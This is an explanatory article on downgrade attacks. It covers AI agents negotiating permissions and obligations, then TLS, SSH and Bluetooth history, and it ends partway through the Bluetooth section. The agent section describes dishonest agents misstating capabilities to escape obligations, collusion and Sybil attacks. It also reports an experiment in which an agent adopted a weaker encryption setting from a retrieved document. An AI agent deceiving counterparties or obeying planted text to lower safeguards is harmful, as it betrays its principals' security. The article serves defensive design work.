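# Downgrade attacks on agents that negotiate shared rules of conduct

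## How agents negotiate shared rules and what a downgrade attack is

A downgrade attack is interference that makes parties settle on weaker terms than they would have agreed on without it. The term comes from cryptography, where an attacker makes two computers use an older, breakable form of encryption when both could have used a stronger one. The same attack can happen wherever software negotiates before it acts, which now includes AI agents. An agent here is software that acts for a person or organisation (its principal) without approval of each step. When agents with different principals meet, they may first have to settle what each may do with the other's data, what each must log, and which actions need a human's approval. An attacker who interferes with that negotiation can leave both agents working under rules that neither principal would have chosen. The agents may then follow those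 rules exactly, so their later conduct doesn't look like a breach.

### From two lists to one agreement

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent wants a batch of machined parts, and a supplier's agent handles the order. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of such dealings, describes agents from different organisations exchanging proposals, delegating work and reaching decisions, sometimes with logistics and compliance agents joining before anyone approves a purchase. Buyers already use such agents commercially. The company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, according to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

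Before the two agents exchange drawings or money, they need terms. A simple negotiation has four steps:

1. Each agent advertises what it supports.
2. One or both of them compute the set that the two lists have in common.
3. One agent selects from that set, ideally the strongest option.
4. Both confirm the selection.

Encryption protocols follow this pattern closely. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) describes a version in which the initiator sends its list and the responder picks the strongest option that both support. The responder returns its own list, its pick and a confirmation tag, a short code computed from the new shared key. The initiator goes ahead only if the tag is correct. Reid and colleagues suggest a loosely similar step for commercial terms, in which both agents issue a structured acknowledgement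 of what they think they have agreed before either commits.

The advertising step is poorly protected in current agent protocols. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) examined several of them, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, and found that none cryptographically ties an agent's published list of capabilities to the agent that published it. In A2A, signing the "agent card" that carries this list is optional. The next step, computing the common set, depends on both agents meaning the same thing by the same words. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations may interpret the same field names, units and deadlines differently, so two matching lists can describe different promises.

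### Permissions and obligations

Whether the common set is stricter or looser than the lists behind it depends on what the lists contain.

Permissions are things an agent may do under the agreement. The manufacturer would let the supplier's agent read the drawings, keep a copy, and forward them to a subcontractor. The supplier would let its agent read the drawings, forward them to a subcontractor, and reuse them in quotes for other customers. If the agents keep only the permissions that both sides grant, the agreement allows only reading and forwarding. The result, $P_A \cap P_B$, is stricter than either list. A related rule from Zheng and Zhang also limits permissions. An agent that delegates work may pass on only a subset of the capabilities it holds, so authority can shrink along a chain of agents but never grow.

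Obligations are things an agent must do or must refrain from doing. The manufacturer wants both agents to log every message, get human approval for orders above 5,000 euros, and delete the drawings after delivery. The supplier's list requires them to log every message and report errors within a day. If the agents keep only the obligations that both sides accept, only logging remains. The same operation that tightened the permissions has discarded three of the four obligations (human approval, deletion and error reporting), although one party wanted each of them.

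Taking the union of the two lists instead would keep all four. Where an obligation comes in degrees, the equivalent is to take the stricter value. If one side requires logs to be kept for 30 days and the other for 90, keeping them for 90 satisfies both. However, a party may be unable to do what the other demands. For example, a supplier with nobody on duty at night cannot promise prompt human approval. The manufacturer then needs a floor, which is the weakest set of terms it will accept. If the supplier cannot meet those terms, there is no agreement and no order.

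The two directions can collide over a single wish. Say the supplier does not want its agent to hold copies of other firms' drawings. Written as a permission, "may keep a copy" is missing from the supplier's list, the intersection leaves it out, and copying is forbidden. Written as an obligation, "must not keep a copy" is missing from the *manufacturer's* list, the intersection leaves that out, and copying is allowed. The general rule is elementary set theory. Prohibitions are the complement of permissions, and

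$$\overline{P_A \cap P_B} = \overline{P_A} \cup \overline{P_B}.$$

Software that intersects permissions therefore has to unite prohibitions. Otherwise the outcome depends on how somebody happened to phrase the rule.

An obligation can also weaken without disappearing. Researchers on multi-agent systems commonly model an obligation as having four parts. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) lists them as the debtor (who owes), the creditor (who is owed), the antecedent (under what condition) and the consequent (what is owed). If the condition for human approval rises from 5,000 euros to 50,000, both lists still contain "human approval", so a comparison by name alone would miss the change.

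An attacker's method depends on how the parties settle on terms. If they intersect their permissions, deleting an entry can only tighten the agreement, so an attacker who wants looser terms has to add entries. If they intersect their obligations, the attacker can remove one by deleting it from a single list, but if they take the union, the attacker has to delete it from every list that contains it. Encryption options are alternatives, and the parties use only one, so the attacker deletes the strongest and lets the parties choose the best of what remains.

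### Four causes of a weak agreement

Suppose the manufacturer's agent ends up with logging and nothing else. There are four quite different ways this could have come about.

An on-path attacker, an outsider who can read, drop or change messages between the parties, may have removed options from one of the lists in transit. This is the classic case in cryptography, as in the Logjam attack, which forced encrypted web connections to use deliberately weakened keys.

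The supplier's agent may itself be dishonest about what it supports, wants or will do, and it needs no control over the network to lie. To get lighter obligations, it can understate its abilities ("we have no approval process"). It can also overstate them and then not deliver, which produces an agreement that is strong only on paper, and the manufacturer may have no way of finding out. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, points out that the protocol makes remote agents opaque by design, so a client cannot check what they do with the data it hands over. This problem is worse for rules of conduct than for encryption, because a wrong key fails at once, while an agent can break a promise to delete a file without causing any immediate failure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes that agents make value-based commitments to one another, leaves open the question of how to prevent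 manipulation by agents that falsely claim principled commitments.

Participants may also collude, sometimes by paying one another, to change a joint outcome in their favour. This matters most when more than two parties set a common level. If five firms vote on how much their agents must log, three can agree beforehand to vote low. A single firm can get a similar effect by posing as several, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues note that this threatens any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. Economic theorists study collusion-proof mechanisms, which are rules under which participants do not gain by colluding.

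The supplier may instead be an honest small firm, and the only rule its software can follow is to log messages. The manufacturer may be unhappy with the resulting terms, but nobody interfered with the negotiation, so there was no attack.

The manufacturer's agent can receive the same short list whether an attacker trimmed it, the supplier lied, or the supplier is small and has little to offer. Comparing both sides' records of the messages can expose an on-path attacker, but not a supplier that lied from the start, because both records will contain the same lie. Detecting that lie takes outside evidence of what the supplier can do. A floor on the rules the agent will accept is a cruder defense, but it stops a weak agreement whatever the cause. It also turns away honest small suppliers, and it doesn't protect against a party that agrees to every rule and follows none of them.

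### Downgrade resilience as a game

Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016), in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*, gave the problem its formal definition. Key-exchange protocols let two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and most of them support several versions and algorithms. Each computer starts from a configuration that expresses what it accepts and prefers. A function, Nego, takes the two configurations and returns the option the pair would choose with no active attacker present. A session has suffered a downgrade if it completes, has a genuine partner session at the other end, and nevertheless uses something else:

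$$\text{mode} \neq \text{Nego}(\text{cfg}_A, \text{cfg}_B).$$

A protocol is downgrade-secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing a downgrade. The guarantee holds only for pairs of configurations that meet a stated condition, because some pairs cannot be protected.

Their opening example shows how a protocol with sound signatures can fail. Party A sends a list of mathematical groups it could use for the exchange, some strong and some weak. Party B picks one and signs its choice, but neither party signs A's list. An attacker between them deletes the strong groups, so B sees only a weak one and chooses it. A receives a valid signature on a group it had offered, so it continues, and the attacker breaks the weak key. The signatures all verify because none of them covers the message the attacker changed.

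Gupta and Rana restate the definition as a game. A challenger sets up two honest parties whose lists share a strongest option, $s^{*}$. The parties run one negotiation while the attacker carries all the messages and may read, drop, reorder or rewrite any of them. The attacker wins if either honest party ends up with an option weaker than $s^{*}$. A protocol is downgrade-resilient if every efficient attacker has a negligible probability of winning.

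They play the game on a key exchange that combines a conventional method with one designed to withstand quantum computers. In the plain design the final key depends only on the secrets from the two methods, and an attacker who deletes the quantum-resistant options from both lists wins with probability 1. In the repaired design each party also mixes in a hash, a short fingerprint, of its transcript: the full record of the messages as that party saw them. If the attacker has altered a list, the two transcripts differ, the keys differ, the confirmation tag fails and the initiator aborts. The attacker's probability of winning is then at most

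$$\frac{q_H}{2^{n}} + \text{the probability of forging the tag},$$

where $q_H$ is the number of hash computations the attacker can make and $n$ is the length of the hash in bits. For a 256-bit hash the first term is below $2^{-190}$ for any realistic attacker. The protection costs each party one extra hash and adds no messages.

Of the four causes, this definition covers only the on-path attacker. It excludes dishonest and colluding participants because both parties in the game are honest. It also excludes an honest party that supports little, because that only lowers $s^{*}$, and the attacker does not win when the parties finish on a low $s^{*}$.

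The definition does not count an abort as a win, so an attacker who controls the network can still prevent any agreement. This becomes dangerous when the parties respond with a fallback, which is a retry on weaker terms after a first attempt has failed. The game covers only one negotiation, so if A retries with a shorter list, a new game begins with a lower $s^{*}$, and the attacker has achieved the downgrade by causing failures. Bhargavan and colleagues observe that application developers have built such retry schemes when a protocol was not flexible enough.

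They also point out that if both parties enable an entirely insecure option, no protocol has a cryptographically sound way to stop an attacker from steering them to it. A good protocol can still protect a careless party when the other party is careful. This is a reason to delete insecure options rather than rank them last.

Whether a protocol counts as secure also depends on how Nego is defined. Bhargavan and colleagues allow a much looser version in which Nego returns every option that both sides accept, rather than the best one they both support, and treats them all as equally good. Their flawed example passes as secure under that version, provided the parties' signing keys are honest, because the weak group was on both lists.

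The higher standard, that agents always reach the best common terms, is harder to state for rules of conduct. Gupta and Rana can identify a strongest option because their options have a public ranking. No such ranking exists for choosing between full logging without human approval and partial logging with it, for example, and two principals may honestly disagree about which is stronger. Before anyone can prove that agents meet the standard, the principals have to define "best" or accept a set of outcomes they regard as equally good.

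Finally, the definition takes each party's configuration as given, which is a large assumption for AI agents. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent responsible for encryption settings retrieved a document recommending a weaker setting for compatibility. The agent ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded. With no defence in place, it adopted the weaker setting in all 40 runs, and the effect persisted when the researchers replaced their own agent software with a standard toolkit. Such an agent would then negotiate honestly, but from a list that an outsider had already weakened. Its counterpart would take it for a party that supports little, and even a complete and accurate transcript of the negotiation would show nothing wrong.

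### Research on agents that negotiate

In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of security in systems of connected agents, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025, revised 2026) discuss the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which lets agents that have never met agree in natural language on how they will communicate. They warn that an adversarial agent could use that freedom to talk another into a less secure format, for instance from structured data to free text, on the pretext of compatibility. They call mechanisms that would enforce "Minimum Security Baselines" in such negotiations unexplored, and add that without them agents may give up their safeguards to reach consensus. They list protection against these downgrades among their research priorities.

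The warning is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and the attacker in it is a dishonest participant. Binding the transcript would not help, because the persuasive message really did come from the other party. A floor would help if the agent could not be argued out of it.

Since the survey first appeared, in December 2025, technical proposals have narrowed the gap. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes an extension to MCP in which a client remembers that a server once presented valid credentials and raises a warning if they are later missing. The extension has a strict mode that rejects unsigned servers, but during migration it defaults to a permissive mode that accepts older servers with a warning. One of Zheng and Zhang's eleven security principles requires a protocol to default to its most restrictive behaviour when it meets an error or an ambiguous state, but none requires two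 agents to settle on the best terms they both support. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure between agents, is more direct. It requires agents with no common version to fail explicitly, and requires an agent to refuse the link if the other side offers only an insecure path.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists downgrades among the risks of communication between agents, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes a version downgrade in an agent payments protocol. These works deal with versions, credentials and formats. Less has been written about the minimum levels for logging, data use or human approval that agents would defend while negotiating, though Agent Trust Negotiation, a proposal for agents, directly addresses the negotiation of terms.

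How much an agent needs its own floor depends on what rules already bind the other side. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum common governance between any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can impose any terms. Under federated governance, several organisations join a shared framework with a binding agreement and common infrastructure, such as identity systems and message formats. In open environments, agents cannot assume they share any framework with their counterparties, and they distrust them by default.

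In the federated case, the participants can write the minimum rules into their agreement before any agents meet, so the agents only have to negotiate what goes beyond them. The open case is harder, but it has mostly not arisen in practice yet. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare, even within single organisations, and that most agents that faced the outside world had narrow tasks and strict limits. They recommend that organisations that do send agents into open environments have an explicit policy on which counterparties an agent may deal with, at what stakes, after what verification, and when it must withdraw.

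## TLS and SSH: weakening an encrypted connection during its handshake

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic, and researchers have been finding downgrade attacks on it since the 1990s. TLS began as Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), and its versions, in order, are SSL 2.0 and 3.0, then TLS 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Every connection opens with a handshake. The client, usually a browser, sends the highest version it supports and a list of ciphersuites, which are named bundles of algorithms. The server picks a version and a suite and sends a certificate to prove its identity, and the two sides agree on keys. They share no keys at the start, so the first messages travel unprotected and an on-path attacker can rewrite them. The two sides can detect the change only later in the handshake, if at all.

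### SSL 2.0 and the closing check of SSL 3.0

In SSL 2.0, an attacker could delete the strong cipher suites from the client's list, and both sides would settle on a weak one with no way to detect the change. Wagner and Schneier (1997) called this a ciphersuite rollback in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol*, first published in 1996. Against an active attacker, SSL 2.0 was therefore only as strong as the weakest suite both sides supported. That was very weak, because US law then restricted the export of strong encryption. To comply, developers included "export-grade" suites with 40-bit secret keys and public keys of at most 512 bits.

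SSL 3.0 added a check at the end of the handshake. Each side derives a master secret from the key exchange and uses it to compute a message authentication code (MAC) over its record of the handshake messages. If an attacker has edited the list of ciphers the client offered, the MACs do not match and the connection ends. Neither side is supposed to accept any data until it has verified the other's MAC.

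Wagner and Schneier judged SSL 3.0 a significant improvement but also found gaps in it. Later researchers found most of these gaps again in other forms.

One gap was the version number. Servers still accepted SSL 2.0, so an attacker could rewrite an SSL 3.0 greeting as an SSL 2.0 one and get a handshake with no closing check. The cryptographer Paul Kocher had designed a defence in which a client that supports SSL 3.0 but ends up using SSL 2.0 puts a fixed pattern into the padding of the secret it encrypts for the server, where an old client would put random bytes. A server that supports SSL 3.0 detects the pattern and refuses the connection. The attacker cannot remove the pattern because it is encrypted. Wagner and Schneier pointed out that this works only because SSL 2.0 supported only RSA key exchange, in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's public key.

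Another gap was in the server's signature. In some suites the server creates a temporary public key and signs it with the long-term key from its certificate. The signature covered the numbers in the temporary key but not the key's type. An attacker could therefore make the two sides believe they were using different suites, so that the client read numbers meant for a Diffie-Hellman exchange as an RSA key. (In Diffie-Hellman, each side combines the other's public value with its own private number.) The misread key would have a prime modulus, which makes RSA encryption easy to undo. The attacker could then recover the master secret and forge the closing tags. Some careful implementations would have noticed that the message had the wrong length, but the specification did not require them to check. Wagner and Schneier drew a general rule from such cases: "authenticate what was meant, not what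 was said".

The closing check also did not cover one message, the short notice each side sends when it switches to the new keys. If the agreed suite provided authentication without encryption, an attacker could delete the notices, strip the authentication from everything that followed and alter the data. Netscape's reference code was vulnerable to this attack until its developers corrected it. The simplest fix was to reject a closing check that arrived before the notice.

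They also advised clients to accept Diffie-Hellman parameters only from a fixed public list of safe values. Browsers did not do this, which left them vulnerable to the Logjam attack, published in 2015.

### FREAK and Logjam

The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 dropped the export suites. By 2015 the main browsers no longer offered them, but many servers still accepted them to support old clients, and TLS software still contained the code to handle them. This seemed to put only the old clients at risk, because when a browser offers only strong suites, the best option it shares with the server is strong, whatever else the server supports.

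In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) tested TLS software by sending it messages in orders that the standard forbids. They skipped a message, repeated one, or jumped from one type of handshake into another. The client in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, wrongly accepted 3 of the 83 sequences. One of these errors led to the FREAK attack, which researchers announced on March 3, 2015.

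In an ordinary RSA handshake, the client encrypts its secret with the strong key in the server's certificate. In an export-grade handshake, the server sends an extra message containing a temporary 512-bit key, and the client uses that instead. Faulty clients accepted the extra message in an ordinary handshake too. The attack ran as follows:

1. The client asks for ordinary RSA, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
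2. The server signs a 512-bit key and sends it.
3. The attacker relabels the server's choice as ordinary RSA and forwards the signed key.
4. The signature is valid, because it covers the key and not the suite. The client encrypts its secret with the weak key.
5. The attacker factors the key, recovers the secret and completes the handshake in the server's place.

Most mobile and desktop browsers contained the faulty software, which its developers could fix with a patch. Beurdouche and colleagues traced such faults to how programmers had combined the code for many kinds of handshake. The TLS standard lists the permitted message sequences separately and leaves each developer to merge them. The researchers wrote a stricter controller for OpenSSL and proved by machine that it allowed only the permitted sequences. Partly because of their work, OpenSSL's developers rewrote the library's own controller.

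Logjam, published later in 2015, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself rather than a bug of this kind. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes the same substitution for Diffie-Hellman, where ordinary and export-grade handshakes use messages of identical form. The server chooses the prime number for the exchange and signs it together with its public value, but the signature again does not cover the cipher suite. An attacker can therefore pass a 512-bit prime to a client that asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the client accepts it because it has no rule against this. Bhargavan and colleagues open their paper on downgrade resilience with a simplified version of this attack.

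In both attacks the client applied its minimum standard only to the suite's name, so it would have refused any suite labelled "export" but accepted an export-size key under another label. Browser makers fixed this by setting a minimum size for the prime, and Google's Chrome stopped using this form of Diffie-Hellman. Adrian and colleagues also advised server operators to disable the export suites and use primes of at least 2,048 bits.

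Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to track servers vulnerable to FREAK. In March 2015, Adrian and colleagues ran a similar scan for Logjam.

| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Weak option on the server | Export-grade RSA | Export-grade Diffie-Hellman |
| Weakness in the client | Accepted a message that should not occur | Accepted a 512-bit prime |
| Vulnerable share of servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7%, falling to 6.5% in about a week | 3.4% |
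| Vulnerable share of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains | 8.5% after that week | 8.4% |
| Work needed to break 512 bits | Hours for each key | A week for each prime, then about 70 seconds for each connection |

The FREAK figure probably fell steeply because a few companies served most of the vulnerable sites. According to *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, the vast majority of these sites appeared to belong to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other sites. These companies were already removing the export suites. Progress was slower among all HTTPS servers, where the share fell from 26.3% to 11.8% over the same week.

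Breaking the keys was cheap. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and by 2015 a non-expert could do it in under four hours for 75 dollars on computers rented from Amazon. The price has since dropped further. At the end of 2024, researchers used a rented server that cost about 8 euros to break a 512-bit key for signing email, according to heise's news report *Emails*. Breaking such a key takes less than four days on one cheap machine, according to *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*, an article from SIDN, the registry for Dutch domain names.

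Breaking Diffie-Hellman takes more work at first, but the attacker can reuse most of it. The long part of the calculation depends only on the prime, and two primes accounted for 92% of the popular sites that supported the export option. Adrian and colleagues used roughly 89,000 processor-core hours over a week to complete that part for one prime. They could then break any exchange that used the prime in a median of 70 seconds. In 2019 they estimated that newer software and hardware would have cut the week of preparation to about two days.

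They also estimated how much the downgrade itself contributed. An attacker who could break every 512-bit Diffie-Hellman exchange but only listened could read ordinary browser connections to 118 of the million most popular sites, because browsers and servers almost never chose such a weak exchange on their own. An attacker who also changed messages to force that choice could read connections to 45,100.

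### Why the closing check could not stop them

Both attacks change the handshake messages, so the client and the server finish with different transcripts. The closing check was there to catch exactly that. In Diffie-Hellman suites the two sides compute

$$ms = \text{KDF}(g^{ab}, n_C, n_S), \qquad \text{tag} = \text{MAC}_{ms}(\text{transcript}),$$

where $g^{ab}$ is the shared value from the key exchange, $n_C$ and $n_S$ are random numbers that the client and server sent in the clear, KDF is a function that turns these into a key, and $ms$ is the master secret.

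The tag is meant to show that nobody interfered with the choice of key exchange, but the key used to compute it comes from that same exchange. An attacker who has steered the parties to an exchange it can break learns $g^{ab}$, computes $ms$, and can then make a valid tag for any transcript. It sends the client and the server each a tag over the transcript that party saw, and both checks succeed.

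The check is therefore circular, because it depends on the chosen option being strong to show that nobody tampered with the choice. It catches an attacker who pushes the parties to a weaker option that still takes years to break, but it fails if the attacker can break the option before the handshake ends.

The attacker therefore had to break the weakened key exchange before the client gave up waiting, and there were several ways to do this. Many servers kept the same temporary RSA key for days, so a FREAK attacker could factor it in advance. Logjam's 70 seconds is longer than most browsers wait, but some command-line programs waited indefinitely, and an attacker could hold a Firefox connection open by sending it harmless warnings. Microsoft's TLS library reused its Diffie-Hellman value for two hours, so an attacker could break one connection and use the result on the next.

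A check at the end also comes too late to protect data already sent. To save time, some browsers used False Start, which let them send data before receiving the server's tag. Beurdouche and colleagues found that an attacker could delete the server's temporary key from such a handshake, and some clients would fall back on the permanent key in the certificate. The two sides detected the deletion at the end and the connection failed, but by then the browser might already have sent a password or login cookie. An attacker who had recorded that data could read it after obtaining the server's permanent key.

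### POODLE: causing failures

Unlike the attacks described so far, POODLE, published by Möller, Duong and Kotowicz in October 2014, did not require the attacker to alter messages or hide the alteration. It exploited a browser workaround that is not part of the TLS handshake. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) explains that some clients responded to a failed handshake by trying again with an older version, whatever the reason for the failure. Developers called this the "downgrade dance". Clients did it because some badly written servers dropped the connection when offered a version they did not know, instead of answering with an older one.

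An attacker only had to keep dropping the client's first message until the client offered SSL 3.0. Browsers and servers could end up on this eighteen-year-old protocol even when both supported TLS 1.2. A flaw in how SSL 3.0 padded data before encryption then let the attacker decrypt parts of the traffic, such as the cookies that keep a user logged in.

The closing check could not detect the downgrade because each retry is a new handshake with its own transcript. In the last handshake, the client itself offered SSL 3.0 and the server accepted it. The tag did not cover the earlier attempts.

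In April 2015 Möller and Adam Langley published RFC 7507, an internet standard that fixed the problem by having clients tell the server when they are retrying with an older version. The client adds a special value to its list of cipher suites to show that it would have preferred a newer version. A server that supports a newer version then refuses the connection, because its age can't have caused the earlier failure. An old server doesn't recognise the value, so it ignores it and connects as before.

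A client alone cannot distinguish an attack from an old server, because in both cases it sees only a failed attempt. The signal leaves the decision to the server, since only the server can check which versions it supports. However, an ordinary network fault can also lead to a refusal. If the client retries with an older version after the fault, a modern server rejects the retry, and the client has to start again with its newest version.

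An attacker could try to delete the signal from the list of suites. The closing check prevents this in POODLE, because the padding flaw reveals pieces of data after the handshake and does not reveal the master secret. If the older version allowed a key exchange that the attacker could break in time, the attacker could delete the signal and forge the tags, as in Logjam. The signal also has no effect until both the browser and the server have been updated. The more lasting fix was for browsers to stop retrying with old versions and to drop SSL 3.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes TLS, prohibited in June 2015.

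### What TLS 1.3 changed

The IETF was drafting TLS 1.3 while these attacks came out, and Bhargavan and colleagues found three similar downgrades that were possible in the tenth draft. An attacker could change the version in the client's greeting to TLS 1.2 and then exploit that version's weaknesses. It could also drop messages until the client fell back to TLS 1.2 by itself. Finally, it could insert a request to repeat the greeting with a different Diffie-Hellman group. This worked because the transcript hash restarted after such a request and no longer covered the earlier messages. Later drafts continued the hash across the repeated greeting.

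The finished standard, published in 2018, has three defences that matter here.

In TLS 1.3, the server signs a hash of the whole handshake so far, including the client's list and its own choice, with the long-term key from its certificate. In TLS 1.2, the signature covered only the two random numbers and the temporary key. The signing key does not come from the negotiated exchange, so the check on the negotiation no longer depends on the strength of that exchange. An attacker who steers the parties to a weak exchange may learn the master secret, but still cannot produce the server's signature on a transcript that the server never saw. The handshake still ends with a closing tag.

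The signature depends on a secure hash function. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 used MD5 and SHA-1, which both have known weaknesses, in the closing check. In an attack called SLOTH, Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed how an attacker might find two different transcripts with the same hash, so the check would pass even though the messages differed.

**A pattern in the server's random number.** The new signature protects only TLS 1.3 handshakes, so an attacker can still try to make a client and server use TLS 1.2, where the old signature applies. To counter this, a TLS 1.3 server that receives a greeting asking for an older version ends its random number with a fixed eight-byte pattern. A client that supports TLS 1.3 aborts if it finds the pattern in a reply that selects an older version. The attacker cannot erase the pattern because the old signature covers the random numbers. A client that has fallen back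 to an older version after dropped messages will also find the pattern if it makes the same check on its retries.

Kocher used the same trick in the 1990s, but his marker went from client to server inside the RSA encryption, while this one goes from server to client inside a signature. Both times, the designers put a new warning into a field that the old protocol already protected, so they did not have to change that protocol. This marker has a similar limit. When a TLS 1.2 connection uses plain RSA key exchange, the server sends no temporary key and signs nothing during the handshake, so only the closing check protects the marker.

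TLS 1.3 limits the damage from a successful attack on the negotiation by offering fewer options. It has no export-grade suites and no plain RSA key exchange. The server can no longer make up its own Diffie-Hellman prime, because both sides have to choose from a list of named groups, much as Wagner and Schneier had advised. Alashwali and Rasmussen rate the repeated-greeting attack on the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 as only weakening security, because every group it could lead to was still considered safe.

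According to Gupta and Rana's summary, Bhargavan and colleagues proved that authenticating a hash of the complete transcript, as this design does, gives downgrade resilience for the protocol as a whole. They also described general patterns that make a protocol resistant to downgrades by design, and showed how to apply them to existing protocols and to the TLS 1.3 draft. The proof applies only to the protocol as specified, so it does not cover a client that departs from the specification through a fault like the one behind FREAK.

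### Terrapin: losing a message after a sound handshake

Secure Shell (SSH), which administrators use to log in to remote computers, protected its negotiation with a signature long before TLS 1.3. The client and server exchange lists of algorithms, and the server signs a hash that covers both lists and the key exchange. An attacker who deletes an algorithm from either list invalidates the signature. In December 2023, Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk of Ruhr University Bochum published the Terrapin attack, which weakens the connection without invalidating the signature.

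The hash covers only certain messages, but SSH software also accepted others during the handshake, including a type that the receiver ignores. Each side also counts the messages it sends and receives, and the integrity check on encrypted messages includes these counts so that the receiver can detect a missing message. But each side started counting at the first unencrypted message and did not restart the count when encryption began.

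Using both facts, an attacker could insert an ignorable message into the unencrypted part of the handshake, which put the client's count one ahead of the server's. Deleting the server's first encrypted message then made the counts agree again. With certain widely used encryption modes, every later message passed the integrity check, so neither side could tell that anything was missing.

A server often uses the first encrypted message to announce extra features. These include the signature algorithms it accepts when users log in and, in some versions of OpenSSH, a defence against attackers who guess what a user is typing from keystroke timing. If the announcement never arrives, the client treats the server as lacking these features and continues without them. The main encryption stays as strong as the parties agreed, so the practical damage was modest compared with Logjam.

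The developers of OpenSSH and other SSH software responded with a "strict" form of the key exchange. Both sides reset their message counts when encryption begins, and they abort if an unexpected message arrives during the first handshake. They announce support for the strict form in their lists of algorithms, which the signature covers, so an attacker cannot remove the announcement unnoticed. Both sides have to support the strict form, so it doesn't protect an updated client that connects to an old server.

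Terrapin resembles the deletion of the notice in SSL 3.0. In both cases, the designers had protected the messages before and after the switch to encryption, but the attacker removed a message at the boundary. SSH's signature also covered only part of the negotiation. It protected the choice of algorithms but not a later message that settled further terms. Agents that sign an agreement and then exchange a list of additional obligations would have the same problem unless they protected the list and could detect that it was missing.

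### Classifying the attacks, and the old options that remain

Alashwali and Rasmussen examined fifteen published downgrades in TLS and in protocols that use it, and asked four questions about each.

An attacker can downgrade the algorithm, as in FREAK and Logjam, or the protocol version, as in POODLE, or can remove encryption entirely. Email servers are the main example of the last, since many of them send mail in plain text if they cannot negotiate TLS.

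Some attacks exploited faulty software, and others exploited the design of the protocol. A few exploited the trust model, which is the classification's term for the arrangements around the protocol. The DROWN attack of 2016 was one of these. A server with well-written, modern software was still vulnerable if its owner used the same RSA key on another machine that accepted SSL 2.0. The attacker used that machine to decrypt secrets meant for the server.

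*How did the attacker do it?* It modified messages, dropped them or injected new ones.

In thirteen of the fifteen cases, the attacker could break one of the protocol's main guarantees, though Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly assumed the worst case for attacks that nobody had carried out. In the other two, the parties ended up with a less desirable option that nobody could yet break.

The classification assumes an outside attacker on the network, so it has no category for a dishonest participant, though one of its cases comes close. Some companies and antivirus programs place a proxy between the user and the web, which ends the browser's encrypted connection and opens its own to the server. According to measurements that Alashwali and Rasmussen cite, between 10% and 40% of such connections advertised encryption options known to be broken. The browser had negotiated good terms with the proxy,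 but the proxy then offered the server worse ones on the user's behalf. A transcript of either negotiation would have been accurate. An agent that delegates work to another agent can have the same problem, because its own agreement doesn't bind what the second agent negotiates with others.

Nearly all of these attacks depended on an option kept for compatibility, and such options take a long time to retire. The IETF prohibited SSL 2.0 in 2011, about sixteen years after its release, and the DROWN attack still exploited it five years later. The IETF didn't prohibit TLS 1.0 and 1.1 until 2021, although the main browsers had begun to disable them the year before. Servers can also keep using an option after it is prohibited. For example, a 2018 standard requires RSA keys of at least 1,024 bits for email signatures, but in a 2024 survey of popular domains described by SIDN, 1,726 of 476,617 records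 still had shorter keys. That is under 0.4%, but an attacker can look for those domains specifically.

TLS, SSH and other protocols have adopted hybrid key exchanges, like the one Gupta and Rana studied, to withstand quantum computers. Many devices still offer the conventional method on its own so that they can talk to older equipment. In 2026 no attacker can break that method during a handshake, so a final check of the lists, even an older type, would expose someone who deleted the hybrid option. The danger is greater for devices that lack such a check because their makers built their own minimal handshake around the new algorithms. An attacker can record their downgraded traffic and wait for a quantum computer to decrypt it. Gupta and Rana estimate that their repair would add about 12% to the computation in each handshake on a small device and 1.5% to the energy it uses, including the radio.

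## Bluetooth and email: negotiations that accepted almost no protection

Most of the attacks on TLS needed faulty software or an obsolete option that one side should have switched off, but Bluetooth devices and mail servers could follow their standards and still end up with almost no encryption or none. The Bluetooth standard let devices agree on keys so short that anyone could guess them, and the email standard made encryption optional. In both systems, an on-path attacker could also change the negotiation without either side noticing.

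### How two Bluetooth devices agree on a key length

Many headsets, keyboards and file transfers use Bluetooth Classic. Two devices first pair, often with the user's confirmation, and store a shared secret called the link key. For each later connection, they derive a new 16-byte encryption key from the link key and negotiate how much of its strength to keep. One device proposes a length between 1 and 16 bytes, and the other accepts it, proposes a lower number or gives up. If the other proposes a lower number, the first device has the same choices.

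Bluetooth devices have negotiated the length of their encryption keys since the first version of the standard. The designers included this negotiation to cope with national restrictions on encryption and to make later upgrades easier. The export-grade suites in TLS also arose from such restrictions, but the owner of a Bluetooth device could not turn off short keys. Antonioli, Tippenhauer and Rasmussen (2019), in *The KNOB is Broken*, read the standard as requiring every device to support all key lengths from 1 to 16 bytes.

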